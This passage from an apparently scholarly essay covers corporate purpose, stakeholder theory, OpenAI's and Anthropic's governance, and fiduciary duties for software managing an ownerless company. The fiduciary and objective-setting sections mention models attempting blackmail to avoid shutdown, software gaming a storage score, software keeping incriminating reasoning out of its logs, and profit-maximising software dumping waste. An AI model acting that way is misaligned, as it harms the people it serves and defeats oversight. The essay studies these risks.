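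Jensen (2001) argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that managers need a single measure of success because it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension. Suppose the storage company had a human manager and told her to serve its customers, its technician and its neighbours. She could cut prices, raise the technician's pay or buy quieter fans, and each choice would serve one of those groups. Because she could defend almost any decision, it would be impossible to show that she had done the job badly, as one could if her task were to raise the company's market value.

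This logic still allows a company to have several aims if they are weighted against each other. A founder could tell the manager to count each dollar of harm to the neighbours as 50 cents of lost profit, which would again give the manager one number to maximise. The argument is strongest against unweighted lists of aims, like those in most mission statements and Delaware's public benefit statute.

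Jensen chose market value as the measure because economic theory implies that society is best off when every company maximises it, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke. Disputes about corporate purpose are often about companies that impose such costs, so the second condition fails in many of the most important cases.

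Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that many companies should serve their shareholders, but add that shareholders care about more than money. Their main example can be adapted to the storage company while it still has shareholders. With cheap, dirty electricity, the company makes $150,000 and causes $60,000 of pollution damage to other people. With clean electricity, it makes $100,000 and causes none. Dirty electricity gives the company a higher market value, but society gains only $90,000 from it after the damage, compared with $100,000 from clean electricity.

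A shareholder who counts each dollar of damage as λ dollars of lost profit will vote for clean power if 100 is greater than 150 − 60λ, which means λ must be above 5/6, or about 83 cents per dollar of damage. The size of the holding makes no difference, because Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for damage in proportion to the shares they own.

Their conclusion depends on the damage being inseparable from the business. If the company were deciding whether to give $50,000 to charity, shareholders could make the same donation from their dividends, and Friedman would be right to leave the choice to them. But shareholders may be unable to clean up pollution as cheaply as the company can avoid it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder worried about mass killings might achieve less by donating the profits to gun control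 than the company would by not selling the magazines.

Like Jensen, Hart and Zingales want managers to answer to one group. They would have shareholders decide how to weigh competing goals by voting on company policy. This partly meets Jensen's objection, although a vote on electricity gives a manager little guidance on many later decisions.

### How a company can drift towards profit

Shareholders who would vote for clean power might still sell the company to someone who will use dirty power. If investors expect clean power, the company is worth $100,000. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120,000 for all the shares and announces that, once he has a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at a price that values the whole company at $110,000. Each small shareholder reasons that her decision won't change the result and that she will get less if she holds out. They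 all sell, and the bidder gains $30,000 by switching to dirty power.

A bidder with a conscience has no similar opportunity, because he would have to pay $150,000 for the dirty company and, after cleaning it up, would own a business that made $100,000. Hart and Zingales call this one-way movement from clean to dirty "amoral drift".

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that takeover bids of this kind are now hard to make in the United States, because courts restrict them and poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a vote. They think the drift continues partly because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. *eBay v. Newmark* gives Delaware directors more reason for that belief than Hart and Zingales allow.

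Competition does not always make the drift worse. Suppose the storage company sells 10,000 units a year, which cost it $8 each with clean power and $5 with dirty power, and dirty power causes $40,000 of damage however much the company sells. At a price of $10, clean power earns $20,000 and dirty power earns $50,000, so staying clean costs the shareholders $30,000. If competition lowers the price to $7, clean power loses money, and the company can avoid polluting only by closing. Dirty power would earn $20,000, so refusing to pollute now costs the shareholders $20,000. The λ needed for a clean vote therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

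Hart and Zingales warn that this result leaves out a lot. Managers and workers may want the company to survive no matter what, shareholders may care less about ethics as they become poorer, and a dirty rival may take the customers of a clean company that closes.

A founder who wants to stop the drift can write a mission into the charter, keep control through shares with extra votes, or appoint directors who share her views and will choose their own successors. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts would enforce a mission, because judges rarely overrule directors. They think self-selecting boards work well in charitable foundations, which mostly decide where money should go, but can protect incompetent managers in a business. They prefer shareholder votes. *The New Corporate Governance* (2022) notes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on social and environmental issues, sometimes in favour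 of actions that may reduce market value.

### The Business Roundtable's promise

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The association had endorsed shareholder primacy since 1997. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed themselves to "deliver value" to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

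Bebchuk and Tallarita (*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, 2022) collected more than 600 documents from the 128 listed US companies in the group and looked for changes over the next two years. In that time, 105 updated their governance guidelines, which set out the board's duties. Only nine changed the language about corporate purpose, while 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the first anniversary of the statement and left in a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

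Some shareholders sent 26 of the companies more than 40 proposals about carrying out the statement, and all 26 opposed them. Most replied that signing did not require any change in how they treated stakeholders. Companies also continued to pay directors in ways that tied the directors' interests to the share price.

This is strong evidence that the companies did not regard the statement as a binding commitment. It is weaker evidence about their conduct, because a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. Delaware law may also have discouraged new wording, since the state's courts expect directors to serve shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show*, instead infer that the signatories planned no real change, because such a change would have required them to deal with the constraints in Delaware law, and neither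 they nor the Roundtable mentioned them.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared the conduct of 141 listed signatories with that of other companies, weighted to match the signatories on characteristics such as size and industry. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, and their carbon emissions were no lower and sometimes higher. None of these gaps narrowed after the companies signed. Yet commercial ratings of social responsibility placed the signatories higher, perhaps because such ratings tend to reward more disclosure.

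The statement cannot have caused the worse record before 2019, and companies with poor records may have had more reason to sign. The lack of improvement afterwards is more relevant, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal had only a short period to study and caution that companies might still improve later. Recorded violations also exclude lawful harms, such as closing a factory that supports a town.

The Roundtable's president disagreed with its critics, writing in 2020 that companies had held to their commitments. *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* (Glambosky, Jory and Ngo, 2023), subtitled "A vindication of stakeholder theory", examines how share prices reacted to the announcement. But share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, so they cannot show whether workers or neighbours became better off. Even people who want companies to look beyond profit had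 doubts about the statement. Zingales called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite", according to Fortune (2021).

### Companies that changed their legal form

A public benefit corporation makes a firmer promise, because its directors have a legal duty to weigh the mission. The form does not prevent companies from raising money. In *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) studied all the public benefit corporations registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024, more than 6,000. Of those that were start-ups, 11.2 per cent had raised venture capital within three years of their founding, compared with 5.6 per cent of ordinary Delaware start-ups. The gap remained after they allowed for industry, location and year of incorporation.

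They attribute much of this to investors who care about social goals. Funds that stated such goals were more likely to back public benefit corporations, and investment fell in states that stopped public pension funds from considering anything but financial returns. This fits Hart and Zingales's claim that some shareholders want more than money. It also suggests that a company's mission may depend on who its investors are, since later investors with different preferences could press for something else.

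Benefit corporation status does not seem to have much effect on survival either. *Social Mission and Startup Survival* (Staples and Sharma, 2026) followed benefit corporations founded in California in 2012 and 2013. By 2025, 18 of 99 (18 per cent) were still active, compared with 34 of 138 ordinary corporations chosen at random (25 per cent). In samples of this size, that difference could be due to chance. The companies were not matched by industry, which could also hide a real difference.

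Neither study measured whether public benefit corporations treat people better, and Chen and Mezzanotti note that the legal form does not guarantee that managers will run the company differently. They also cite evidence for Jensen's side. After Nevada weakened shareholder primacy, affected public companies ended up with weaker governance and lower investment.

Charters give some indirect evidence of how firmly companies bind themselves to a stated purpose. Delaware lets a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one through a simple charter amendment, but it also allows charter terms that strengthen the commitment. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) compared each of the 19 public benefit corporations listed by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies created to make acquisitions, with 20 ordinary corporations. Some of the 19 did little to strengthen their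 commitment. Those whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to use the stronger terms, so Dammann thinks inexperience may partly explain the weakness. A founder who wants a lasting mission evidently needs to do more than choose the right legal form.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that a company under pressure to make money would build dangerous AI, so besides choosing a corporate form, they tried to protect their boards from investors.

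OpenAI began as a charity that relied on donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its purpose of developing AI for the benefit of the public. When it needed more money than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries under the charity's control. Investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

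In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Large numbers of employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, which had invested billions, promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left. One of them later said they had dismissed him to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, adapts Hart and Zingales's theory to explain these events. OpenAI had no scattered shareholders who might sell to a ruthless bidder, but it paid its employees partly in equity, a share in future profits, and Microsoft had a similar interest. The chapter calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they wanted profit as much as any shareholder and the company could not function without them. A sale of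 employees' equity in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. Altman had said that losing Microsoft's servers would in effect paralyse the company's work.

On this account, the board lost even though it had all the legal powers it needed. It could dismiss the chief executive but could not make employees work for his successor. An organisation without staff or computers would not have advanced the mission.

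The chapter acknowledges that its account of employees' motives is speculative. Employees may have trusted Altman's judgement or objected to a sudden, unexplained decision, and a nonprofit that paid only salaries might have faced the same revolt. The financial explanation is still plausible, because outside investors were withdrawing from a deal that would have let employees sell their equity, and were considering whether to value that equity at zero.

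In its defence, OpenAI has argued that a mission is useless without the money to pursue it, and that donations and capped profits could not cover the enormous cost of developing advanced AI. In October 2025 it converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. According to Chen and Mezzanotti, OpenAI said the new structure would let it raise capital while keeping "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Altman pointed out that Anthropic and other rivals already used the same structure.

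State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware and California before it could convert. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general announced, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and the directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. Profit is not supposed to count in those decisions, which gives directors the kind of priority that Jensen found missing in stakeholder theory. The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions the directors regard as matters of safety. The terms also do not reduce the influence of employees and suppliers, who defeated the board in 2023.

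Outsiders have few ways to enforce such a mission. Usually only a nonprofit's directors and the state attorney general can sue its directors for breaching their duties. Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI at the start, sued it in 2024, accusing it of betraying its mission through its partnership with Microsoft. By then he owned a competing AI company, so he had a commercial motive, whether or not he also wanted to serve the public.

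### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. Its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose special class of shares can elect three of Anthropic's five directors. The trust was to gain this power in May 2027 or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that the fundraising condition would give the trust this power by 2025 at the latest.

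Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much like the self-selecting board that Hart and Zingales described. The arrangement has an advantage over OpenAI's original design because investors and employees, whose cooperation the company needs, still elect two directors. A board that hears their objections early is less likely to be surprised by a revolt, though it may also be more easily persuaded to put profit first.

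*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies two weaknesses in Anthropic's trust. First, trustees serve one-year terms and may not develop much loyalty to the role, and two had already left without being replaced when the paper was written. Second, the trust has no beneficiaries who can sue the trustees, as an ordinary trust does, because it serves a purpose rather than particular people. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company can sue, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Shareholders might well sue trustees who damaged the business, but they have much less reason to sue trustees who allowed something dangerous and profitable.

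Anthropic also depends on much the same kinds of people as OpenAI. Its employees are hard to replace and hold equity, and Google and Amazon have invested large sums. The chapter's prediction of the same drift at both companies rests mainly on a single crisis at one of them. When the chapter appeared, it was still unclear whether Anthropic's trustees would resist a profitable but unsafe decision.

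By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $840 billion, and both companies were reportedly considering a stock market listing, according to Chen and Mezzanotti. A listing would bring in scattered shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's original theory. It would also make Delaware's public benefit duty easier to enforce. While OpenAI is unlisted, shareholders need 2 per cent of its shares to sue, a stake worth almost $17 billion at that valuation. After a listing, $2 million of shares would be enough. Many more people could then sue on behalf of the mission, though few of them would have bought their shares for that reason.

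### A mission without shareholders

An ownerless company would avoid some of these pressures. The storage company has no shares for a bidder to buy, and its software holds no equity that would rise in value if the software neglected the founder's mission. To remain ownerless, the company would also have to pay its technician and server providers fixed sums rather than a share of its profits. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, people paid that way are likely to prefer a stable company to a risky one.

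But the storage company's suppliers could influence it without owning equity. If one firm provided most of the servers, it could demand that the company drop unprofitable customers or spend its surplus on a larger contract. A supplier paid a percentage of the company's revenue would want it to grow, much as a shareholder would. OpenAI's board gave way to people who could stop OpenAI from operating, and some suppliers could likewise stop the storage company from operating.

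Removing shareholders also removes people who might choose to give up profit. In the electricity example, shareholders could choose to close the company if it could survive only by polluting. They would lose $20,000 but keep their savings and other investments. Software whose goal depends on the company's survival could not pursue that goal after the company closed, so it may behave more like the managers and workers who, in Hart and Zingales's account, want to keep the business going no matter what.

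Losing shareholders as enforcers is harder to make up for, even though they are unreliable guardians of a mission. Purpose trusts, the kind of trust Anthropic used, offer one alternative. The creator must name someone who can enforce the trust's terms, and a court will appoint someone if the creator does not. The storage company's founder could try to write a similar role into the operating agreement. The enforcer could sue but would have no vote or claim to profits, so the company would still have no owner. A salaried enforcer would have no financial reason to ignore a profitable breach of the mission, but might also have little reason to look for one.

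Lenders could also have a financial interest in the mission. Scholars have proposed low-interest debt that turns into equity if a company abandons its social purpose. In an ordinary company, this would punish shareholders by reducing their stake. If the storage company issued such debt and then dropped its mission, the lenders would become its owners and could replace the software. The founder would have to find investors willing to accept a low return, and someone other than the software would have to decide whether the company had abandoned its mission.

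## Fiduciary duty when the manager is an algorithm

Whatever a company's purpose, its managers owe fiduciary duties, which require them to be loyal and careful, because the people who depend on them cannot check every decision. Judges developed these duties for human managers, and owners usually sue over a breach. An ownerless company run by software has no owner to sue and may have no human manager to owe the duties.

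### What managers may not do

A lender's lawsuit against the managers of JetDirect, an American private-jet company, illustrates the main duties. According to Potter Anderson's *CML V, LLC v. Bax*, the lender alleged that the managers approved several large acquisitions in 2007 without current financial figures. The duty of care forbids such uninformed decisions. The lender also accused the managers of benefiting personally when the insolvent company sold off its assets. That would breach the duty of loyalty, which forbids managers to serve themselves at the company's expense. Finally, the lender said they had knowingly failed to set up and monitor adequate financial controls, which the duty of oversight requires.

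The duty of loyalty also forbids managers from breaking the law for the company's benefit. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had already pleaded guilty to wilful safety violations over a fire that killed two people, and its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had openly scorned the safety regulators. Shareholders sued the directors and officers for failing to make the company obey mine safety law.

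Strine (2011), the judge in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The state lets corporations pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so a manager who knowingly breaks the law to raise profits is disloyal even if profits rise. Strine did not find the directors liable. He thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but noted that the directors could point to safety meetings and a violation rate close to the industry average.

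This rule covers some cases in which the threat of damages is too weak. The storage company with $5 million in assets had no financial reason to spend $1 million on protecting medical records. If a statute required the upgrade, a manager who knowingly skipped it to save money would breach the duty of loyalty, even if the manager had calculated the savings correctly.

Lawyers often call oversight claims *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 Delaware decision. The judge in that case described them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders must show that directors failed to make a good-faith effort, not just that the outcome was bad. Winning was harder still in Massey's case, because a clause in its charter protected directors from some kinds of liability. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* explains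 that the shareholders therefore had to prove that independent directors acted with "scienter", or knowledge of wrongdoing.

Directors cannot escape the duty by avoiding bad news. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders had alleged facts suggesting the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety.

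### Whether software could meet these standards

Software cannot owe a duty in the strict legal sense, because it is not a legal person. A court could still judge its decisions by the standards for human managers, if those standards make sense for a program.

The duty of care is the easiest to apply, since judges mostly look at how a manager reached a decision. Suppose the storage company's software signs a $300,000 server contract. If its logs show that it compared 40 current offers, it took more care than most people would. If it relied on a single two-year-old quotation, it was careless, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Choosing the standard is harder. A court that asked what a careful person would do might expect too little of a program that can read 40 offers in seconds, but if it used the best available program as the standard, it would find fault with almost every company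 that used an older one.

The duty of loyalty is meant for managers whose interests can conflict with the company's. A program has no personal finances or relatives to favour, but it can still have objectives that conflict with the company's. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI agent's objectives emerge from its training, its instructions and its accumulated memories, and that nobody fully controls the result. They cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Those tests were artificial, but they show that a program can act to keep itself running at the expense of the people it works for. The storage company's software might, for example, reject a cheaper provider because the move would require a different model. A court could identify the conflict from the rejected offer and the higher cost, without deciding whether the software wanted anything.

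A program that manages a company can also serve an outsider's interests. If a firm that rents out servers built the program that manages a storage company, the program might favour that firm's servers because of how the firm trained it. This resembles an ordinary conflict of interest, except that the firm that gains is outside the company and may owe it no fiduciary duty.

Good faith is the hardest standard to apply because it depends on what the manager knew and intended. Strine expected a trial over Massey to depend on each defendant's state of mind. Suppose the storage company's logs contain twelve warnings about a leak, then a calculation that the fine would cost $200,000 and the repair $1 million, then a decision to wait. If a human manager had written this, it would be strong evidence of a knowing breach. A court could reasonably treat the software's record the same way, since the purpose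 of the law is to prevent such decisions and the record shows how this one was made.

Software may leave better evidence of why a decision was made than a board whose members never put their motives in writing. But a model's written explanation does not always match the process that produced its decision. A program could also learn to make the same choice without any incriminating calculations that would appear in its logs, and a rule that relied entirely on those logs would encourage this.

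### AI directors, and people who rely on AI

The argument for putting AI on boards begins with its ability to process information. Dinis (2026), in *¿Gerentes y administradores exclusivamente humanos o ciberadministradores?*, examines whether a "cyber-manager" could replace human managers under European Union law. She credits AI with faster and better-informed decisions and says it can identify risks and find ways to cut costs.

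Massey suggests another possible advantage. The shareholders said that the company's independent directors let Blankenship dominate them and made only token efforts to improve safety. A program could have read every safety citation, and it would have had no friendship with Blankenship to protect. It would also have had no reason to stay silent to keep its seat, unless someone had trained or instructed it to do so.

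That exception is a serious weakness, because someone has to choose the program and write its instructions. If the chief executive does, the AI director may be more obedient than any human. Boards also benefit from disagreement, and five directors running on one model might all overlook the same danger. Having someone independent of management select and test the program would address both problems, but that person would then be doing much of a director's job.

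A human director also has personal money and a reputation at stake. Strine doubted that even Massey's wealthy directors could pay enough compensation to matter next to the company's value, and noted that insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing. But the fear of liability can still make a director ask questions, and an AI director would need some other reason to ask them. The case for AI as an adviser to the board is much stronger than the case for giving it a vote, because the board can use its analysis either way.

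For now, fiduciary duty stays with humans. Delaware corporations must have human directors, and a board that lets software set prices is still responsible for supervising it. Dinis argues that managers must understand AI well enough to choose suitable systems, and that AI must not become an excuse for avoiding responsibility.

It is less clear what supervision requires, because Arbel and colleagues note that people delegate to AI precisely to avoid reviewing each decision. A board cannot approve every price, but it can test the software, set limits and have someone report violations. If the reports showed that the software was fixing prices with competitors and the directors left it running, they would be in much the same position as Massey's board allegedly was. If the software broke the law in a way that no reasonable test had revealed, a claim against them would probably fail. Opaque software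 therefore makes it easier for directors to say they did not know, although *Marchand* suggests that having no monitoring system would itself count against them.

Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* gives a human who manages an LLC an additional defence. She is not liable for breach of fiduciary duty if she relied in good faith on the operating agreement, unless the agreement provides otherwise. If the storage company's agreement told its one human manager to carry out whatever the software decided, she could say that she followed the agreement. The defence would be much weaker if she knew that the software was breaking the law.

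### Who can sue

When a manager harms a company, the legal claim belongs to the company. The managers normally decide whether the company sues, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. A derivative suit therefore lets an owner bring the claim on the company's behalf.

Suppose that, while the storage company still has members, a manager uses its money to overpay a firm she owns by $500,000. A member with a 10 per cent interest sues and wins. The $500,000 goes to the company, so the member's interest rises in value by only about $50,000. A court may award the member reasonable legal expenses out of the recovery. Without such awards, few small owners could afford to bring such a case.

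The right to sue directors for betraying their company depends on who owns the company and has little to do with who suffered most. After the mine explosion, Massey agreed to merge with another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources. Massey's shareholders asked Strine to stop the merger because their claims against the directors would pass to Alpha, but he refused, and they received Alpha shares and cash. Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017) reports that the court later dismissed the claims because the shareholders had given up their Massey shares in the merger. The miners' families could sue over the deaths, but those lawsuits were separate from any claim that the directors had betrayed the company.

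Creditors can sometimes take the owners' place in suing to enforce managers' duties. In 2007 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a creditor of an insolvent corporation may bring a derivative suit, as Morgan Lewis' *Separate and Unequal* (2011) recounts. JetDirect's lender tried to bring one too, but JetDirect was an LLC. The Delaware Code allows only a member or an assignee (someone to whom a member has transferred an interest) to bring a derivative suit for an LLC. In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this wording excludes creditors. The court did not decide whether JetDirect's managers had breached their duties.

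The lender argued that the result was absurd, since creditors of an insolvent LLC bear its losses just as creditors of an insolvent corporation do. The court conceded that this might be true but left the choice to the legislature, according to National Law Review's *Creditors of Delaware LLC Do Not Have Standing to Sue Derivatively*. The court also thought creditors could protect themselves by contract. JetDirect's lender could realistically have done so by demanding audited accounts before it lent, but that is less realistic for a storage customer who pays a few dollars a month.

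The lender also claimed that the legislature had unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers. Delaware's constitution preserves the powers the English Court of Chancery had in 1792, but the judges replied that LLCs did not exist then. A sympathetic judge would therefore have little room to create a new kind of plaintiff for an LLC that has no members. Founders would not necessarily find a more generous rule elsewhere. In the District of Columbia, for example, only members can bring derivative suits on behalf of an LLC (D.C. Code, *Proper plaintiff*).

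### Duties that an agreement can remove

A founder can also use a Delaware LLC's agreement to restrict or eliminate the fiduciary duties themselves. If the agreement does not address them, Delaware courts apply the ordinary fiduciary rules. The agreement cannot eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise in every contract. Morris James describes this covenant as a ban on arbitrary or unreasonable conduct that deprives the other side of the benefits of the bargain.

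For example, suppose the agreement promises a member $100,000 in any year that ends with more than a million files in storage. On 31 December the manager deletes enough unclaimed files to bring the total to exactly a million, solely to avoid the payment. If the agreement does not address this tactic, a court might well hold that the deletion broke the implied covenant.

The covenant is much narrower than a fiduciary duty. Morris James' *Chancery Rejects Attempt to Disguise Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim* (2025) explains that a fiduciary must deal fairly with the company and its members, while a party to a contract only has to act in good faith towards the contract's terms and purpose.

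A recent dispute over CityMD, an American chain of urgent-care clinics, shows how much difference this makes. Doctors who had founded CityMD held a minority interest in its parent LLC, and the investment firm Warburg Pincus held 60 per cent through its funds. When VillageMD bought the business for about $9 billion, the Warburg funds received only cash, while the doctors received part of their payment in VillageMD shares. In early 2024 a write-down of about $12 billion at VillageMD became public, and the doctors sued.

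The plaintiffs lost in 2025, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (Kaplan and Lutz, 2026) explains that the LLC's agreement had waived fiduciary duties and let the Warburg funds act in their own interests. The agreement also set out a voting procedure for unequal treatment, which the company had followed. The implied covenant fills gaps in a contract, and the judge found none.

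### When no member is left

Under Delaware law, the storage company's founder can waive the software's duties before she leaves, though she may not need to. Even if she keeps every duty in the agreement, no member will remain to enforce them, and *CML V v. Bax* prevents creditors from suing on the company's behalf. The company can still sue in its own name, but the software decides whether it does.

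An assignee, such as an investor who had bought the founder's right to future profits, would be an exception because it could bring a derivative suit without having a vote. But a human investor with a right to the profits would be a residual claimant, so the company would no longer be ownerless.

The implied covenant adds little. It protects the parties to an agreement from each other, and once the founder has gone, the only obvious party is the company itself. Each customer's storage contract also contains an implied covenant, but it protects the customer's files and doesn't restrict how the company spends its surplus. Outsiders would also find it hard to end the company. The Delaware Code lets a court dissolve an LLC that can no longer follow its agreement, but only a member or manager may apply. After the company's certificate of formation is cancelled, any creditor, or anyone else with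 good cause, may ask for a receiver to take charge of what is left.

The table shows who can act when managers breach their duties. The first four rows follow Delaware law, and the last gives the usual American position.

| Type of company | Who can sue managers on its behalf | What the attorney general can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, and creditors if it is insolvent | Seek revocation of its charter for serious abuse |
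| Public benefit corporation | The same, but only shareholders with a minimum stake can enforce the duty to balance profit and public benefit | Seek revocation of its charter for serious abuse |
| LLC with members | Members and assignees | Seek cancellation of its certificate for abuse |
| Zero-member LLC | Nobody, unless an assignee remains | Seek cancellation of its certificate for abuse |
| Nonprofit | Usually only its own directors | Sue the directors for breach of duty |

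### A public enforcer or a guardian

Delaware's attorney general can already ask the Court of Chancery to cancel the certificate of formation of an LLC formed there, including one without owners, for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence (Delaware Code, *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings*, 2026). *Delaware A.G. Obtains Cancellation of LLC Certificate of Formation* (Pileggi, 2019) reports that she used this power against several LLCs connected with Backpage.com, a classified advertising website allegedly involved in crime. Doing business with no members and no human manager might count as misuse of the LLC form, but the statute's wording does not settle this.

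Open Casebook describes cancellation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. It would be a poor response to software that had only wasted $1 million or drifted from the founder's mission, because it would destroy the company that the duties are meant to protect. The attorney general might also never hear of an overpriced server contract, whereas Backpage was a public website.

A legislature could let the attorney general supervise ownerless companies, as the office already does nonprofits, with power to sue over mismanagement and demand reports. Founders could not write this supervision out of the agreement. It might still fail if software formed companies faster than officials could read their reports. A fee on each ownerless company could pay for more staff, but some founders would then register in another state.

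A private guardian, like the enforcer of a purpose trust, could watch one company more closely. The guardian would need to be a party to the operating agreement, with an express right to enforce its terms, because being named in it would not make someone a member or an assignee who could bring a derivative suit. Damages would be of little use to a guardian who had lost nothing, so the remedy to seek would be an order making the company comply.

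Delaware's rules for companies whose last member has left allow a more promising arrangement. The company's agreement can let a new member join later, with membership backdated to the day the last one left. The founder could give a charity the right to join if, for example, the software lent money or let the company's reserves fall below $500,000. The charity could then sue as a member. Because its membership would date back to the founder's departure, it could probably also sue over what the software had done since then. A charity has no owners, so the company would remain ownerless as long as the charity's human directors got no vote on control of the company.

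The charity would have to join within the period the agreement allows, and it would need regular accounts to know when to act. The founder would also have to want a guardian. A founder who meant to put her software beyond human interference would leave the clause out unless the law required it.

Even a guardian with a clear right to sue would need an unusual remedy. A derivative suit normally makes the managers repay the company, but a program has no money of its own. The guardian might recover something from the firm that supplied a faulty program, a claim the program might never bring. Otherwise, the useful court orders would be to limit the program's spending, put a receiver in charge or replace the program. If the court replaced it, someone would have to decide the new program's objective.

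## What a company pursues when software sets its objective

A founder who sets the storage company's objective has to state its purpose in a form that software can apply to every decision. Suppose she wants the company to preserve scientific data reliably and cheaply. A human manager could work from that sentence, because he could ask her what it meant and make sensible guesses about what it left out. Software that compares thousands of possible decisions needs a way to rank them, and the simplest is to give each one a score.

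### From a purpose to a number

The founder might score the software on how much data the company holds at the end of each year, with a deduction for every dollar it spends. The software could raise this score by storing duplicates. It could also save money by not testing its backups, since an unreadable file takes up as much space as a readable one. The founder can add a deduction for each trick she foresees, but once she has left, there may be nobody with the power to correct the formula.

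The founder also has to choose the period over which the software counts cash. If only this year's cash counts, the software will not buy a $10,000 server that would bring in $8,000 this year and $8,000 next year. An objective with no end date usually needs a discount rate, which makes later gains and losses count for less. At 10 per cent a year, a loss of $100 million 50 years from now counts as about $850,000 today. Software using that rate would spend very little on keeping an archive safe for the founder's grandchildren.

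Current language models can follow instructions in ordinary words, so the founder could give the software her sentence instead of a formula. The model's training would then determine how it weighed reliability against price, so she would be leaving that choice largely to the model's developer. If the company later kept whichever version of the software earned the most, profit would become the objective in practice, even though the sentence had not changed.

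### When only one task counts

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why a strong reward for one task can damage another. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. This can happen even if the tests are accurate, because teachers have limited time and a stronger reward for scores draws more of it away from other work.

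Suppose the storage company's software can devote 100 hours of computing time a week to finding customers or checking backups. Each activity is worth $10,000 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours add the most value. An even split produces about $71,000 from each activity, or $141,000 in total. If the score counts only new customers, the software will spend all 100 hours finding them. Its score rises from $71,000 to $100,000, but the total value falls from $141,000 to $100,000.

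When an employer cannot measure an important task, Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward for the task it can measure, and sometimes paying a fixed wage. This relies on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Software driven only by a score would have nothing to pursue if the founder removed that score. A language model may be different, because its training can give it tendencies that do not come from the business score, such as helpfulness. Jensen's single measure of success is therefore riskiest for software that has no other source of good conduct.

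### Contracts with gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's objective to an incomplete contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Nobody can write a contract that covers every event or, for similar reasons, a reward that is right in every situation. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward does not account for it, the robot may knock it over, whereas a human worker would walk around it.

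The worker's contract probably doesn't mention vases either. But courts read unwritten terms into contracts, other people disapprove of carelessness, and the worker can predict both. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers should try to build AI that similarly uses surrounding norms and laws to fill gaps in its written objective.

Language models have part of what this requires, because their training data include a great deal about what people consider acceptable. A model can usually explain that a customer should get a refund for a broken product, but it may still refuse the refund when its instructions reward profit. Courts would also do less to fill the gaps in an ownerless company's objective, because few people could sue over it.

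### The law as a price or as a limit

If a company's only objective is profit, a fine is another cost. Suppose an AI-run factory can save $10 million by dumping waste in a river, which would do $30 million of harm to people downstream. The fine is $40 million, but the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The expected fine is therefore $4 million, and dumping adds $6 million to expected profit. Software that maximises profit will dump the waste, although society loses $20 million overall.

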